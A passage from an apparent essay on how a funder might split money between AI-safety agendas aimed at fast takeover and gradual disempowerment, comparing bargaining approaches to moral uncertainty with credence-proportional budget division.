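| Do nothing | 60% |
| The result of the worse agenda under each threat model | 50% |
| Spend everything on A | 0% |

In the last row, moving any money to B would make things worse under fast takeover, so no agreement improves on the fallback under both threat models. A funder who treats current spending as the fallback may never change that spending.

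Bargaining separately over each decision also fails Gustafsson's test. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are two options and the fallback is the worse result on each view, the bargaining solution is a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. In Gustafsson's example, the funder would choose the specialist project 60% of the time, whatever the paper reported. That plan is worth 3.64 on each view, still less than 4. Bargaining once over both decisions, before reading the paper, would lead to the joint project, but the funder would then have to keep to the agreement.

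In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of maximizing expected choice-worthiness. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compares bargaining with a form that uses a structural method to put moral theories on one scale, and leaves open which is better.

### Divided budgets

The simplest compromise is to divide the money in proportion to credence. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between a view that favours global health charities and one that favours helping future people. One proposal is that she give 60% of her donations to global health and the rest to helping future people. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) combines this idea with bargaining. Each theory's representative receives resources in proportion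 to credence in that theory, and the representatives can then make deals.

Dividing the budget in proportion to credence avoids comparing the size of gains across views. Splitting fast takeover into two scenarios changes nothing if both support A, because their shares still add up to 55%. But this method assumes that a view's credence should determine its share of the money. Other methods can also reasonably give different shares. Bargaining gave B 60% of the budget at equal credence when the fallback was to do nothing.

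A dollar also buys different amounts under different threat models. If a useful project against fast takeover costs $10 million and the representative for that threat has only $4 million, the money achieves nothing by itself. The representatives could take turns using the whole budget, one this year and the other next year, but they would have to agree on how much a year's delay matters for each threat.

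Proportional shares are harder to defend when the stakes are known. If a funder has good evidence that gradual disempowerment would do only 1% as much harm as a fast takeover, a proportional split with equal credences would still give half the money to agenda B. A funder who divided the money based on diminishing returns would change the split after learning this, because each dollar would go to the agenda where it did more good.
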